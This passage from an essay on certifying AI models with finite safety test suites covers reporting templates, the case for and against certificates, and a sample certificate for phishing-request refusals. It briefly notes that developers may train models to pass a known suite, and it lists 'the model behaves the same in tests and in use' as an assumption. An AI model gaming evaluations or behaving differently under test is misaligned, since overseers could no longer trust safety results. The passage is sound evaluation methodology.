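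Kaur proposes a reporting template with more than 20 entries, including the exact numbers of trials and failures, the unit of a trial and the strongest claim that the test supports. Developers would also register their harm categories and decision criteria before testing, so that they couldn't choose favourable ones afterwards. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents included the information about related trials that a reader needs to interpret the results. Developers could easily report these figures, because they already have most of them when they run the test.

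### The case for and against certifying on finite suites

Finite suites give real information about common failures, which is the best reason to certify models on them. A few hundred well-chosen random prompts can rule out a failure rate of 1%, and an authority that ignored such a test might approve a model that fails that often. Kaur compares this with medicine, where early drug regulators treated an absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators required trials large enough to support the claims companies wanted to make.

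There is no complete alternative to finite test suites at present. Proofs about large models don't exist yet, and monitoring begins after release. If authorities refused to use finite suites, they would have to rely on the developer's word or forbid release. A shared test also gives governments and companies something definite to base a decision on. Barnett and Thiergart consider this a useful function of evaluations, despite their doubts about what evaluations can prove.

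Experience in other fields is encouraging but ambiguous. Littlewood and Strigini note that Bell telephone switches in the United States, which contained complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. A large outage then occurred on 15 January 1990. Many years of good service had been strong evidence that the switches were reliable on ordinary days, but much weaker evidence that no rare fault could affect many of them together.

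AI developers arguably lack much of what makes certification work for flight software. Aircraft software has a written specification, engineers can read its code, and the aircraft operates within known limits. Developers of language models often have to rely mostly on the test suite to argue that a model is safe. The harms that worry regulators most may also be far too rare for any practical suite to detect, so a certificate would be most reliable for less important failures.

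A certificate can also change how developers and users behave. A company that only has to pass a known suite will train its models to pass it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that schemes based on compliance give developers little incentive to learn which methods prevent failures. Users may read "certified" as a promise about everything the model does and take fewer precautions.

These objections apply mainly to a certificate that states a general conclusion, such as "safe for release", and are much weaker against one that states a bound for a defined class of inputs and lists its assumptions. An authority could require certificates of the second kind for common harms but not accept them as evidence about catastrophic harms. For catastrophic harms, it would have to look at other evidence, such as safeguards, security and the results of skilled attacks, and admit that nobody can yet turn this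 evidence into a reliable number.

### A model certificate

Suppose an evaluator extends the phishing template from the first section into a generator with 400 templates. For each test, the generator picks a template at random and fills it in at random, so the trials are independent. The model complies with 2 of 3,000 requests, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.21%. The certificate could read:

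- Model: version 4.2, with the developer's standard instructions and sampling settings.
- Covered class: single requests in English for a phishing e-mail, as produced by version 3 of the generator. The class excludes other languages, longer conversations, jailbreaks and modified copies of the model.
- Sampling method: 3,000 prompts, which the evaluator drew at random after the developer had finished training and did not show to the developer.
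- Trial unit: one reply to one prompt. Two people read every reply.
- Result: 2 failures. The claim that the model always refuses these requests is false.
- Bound: at most 0.21% of replies in the covered class are failures, with 95% confidence.
- Assumptions: the readers recognise every harmful reply (they caught all 50 that the evaluator planted), and the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. If, in addition, no request is more than three times as likely in use as in the test, the bound for real requests of this kind is 0.63%.
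- Expiry: six months after the test, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its instructions or its settings, if the test prompts become public, or if monitoring shows a failure rate above 0.63%.
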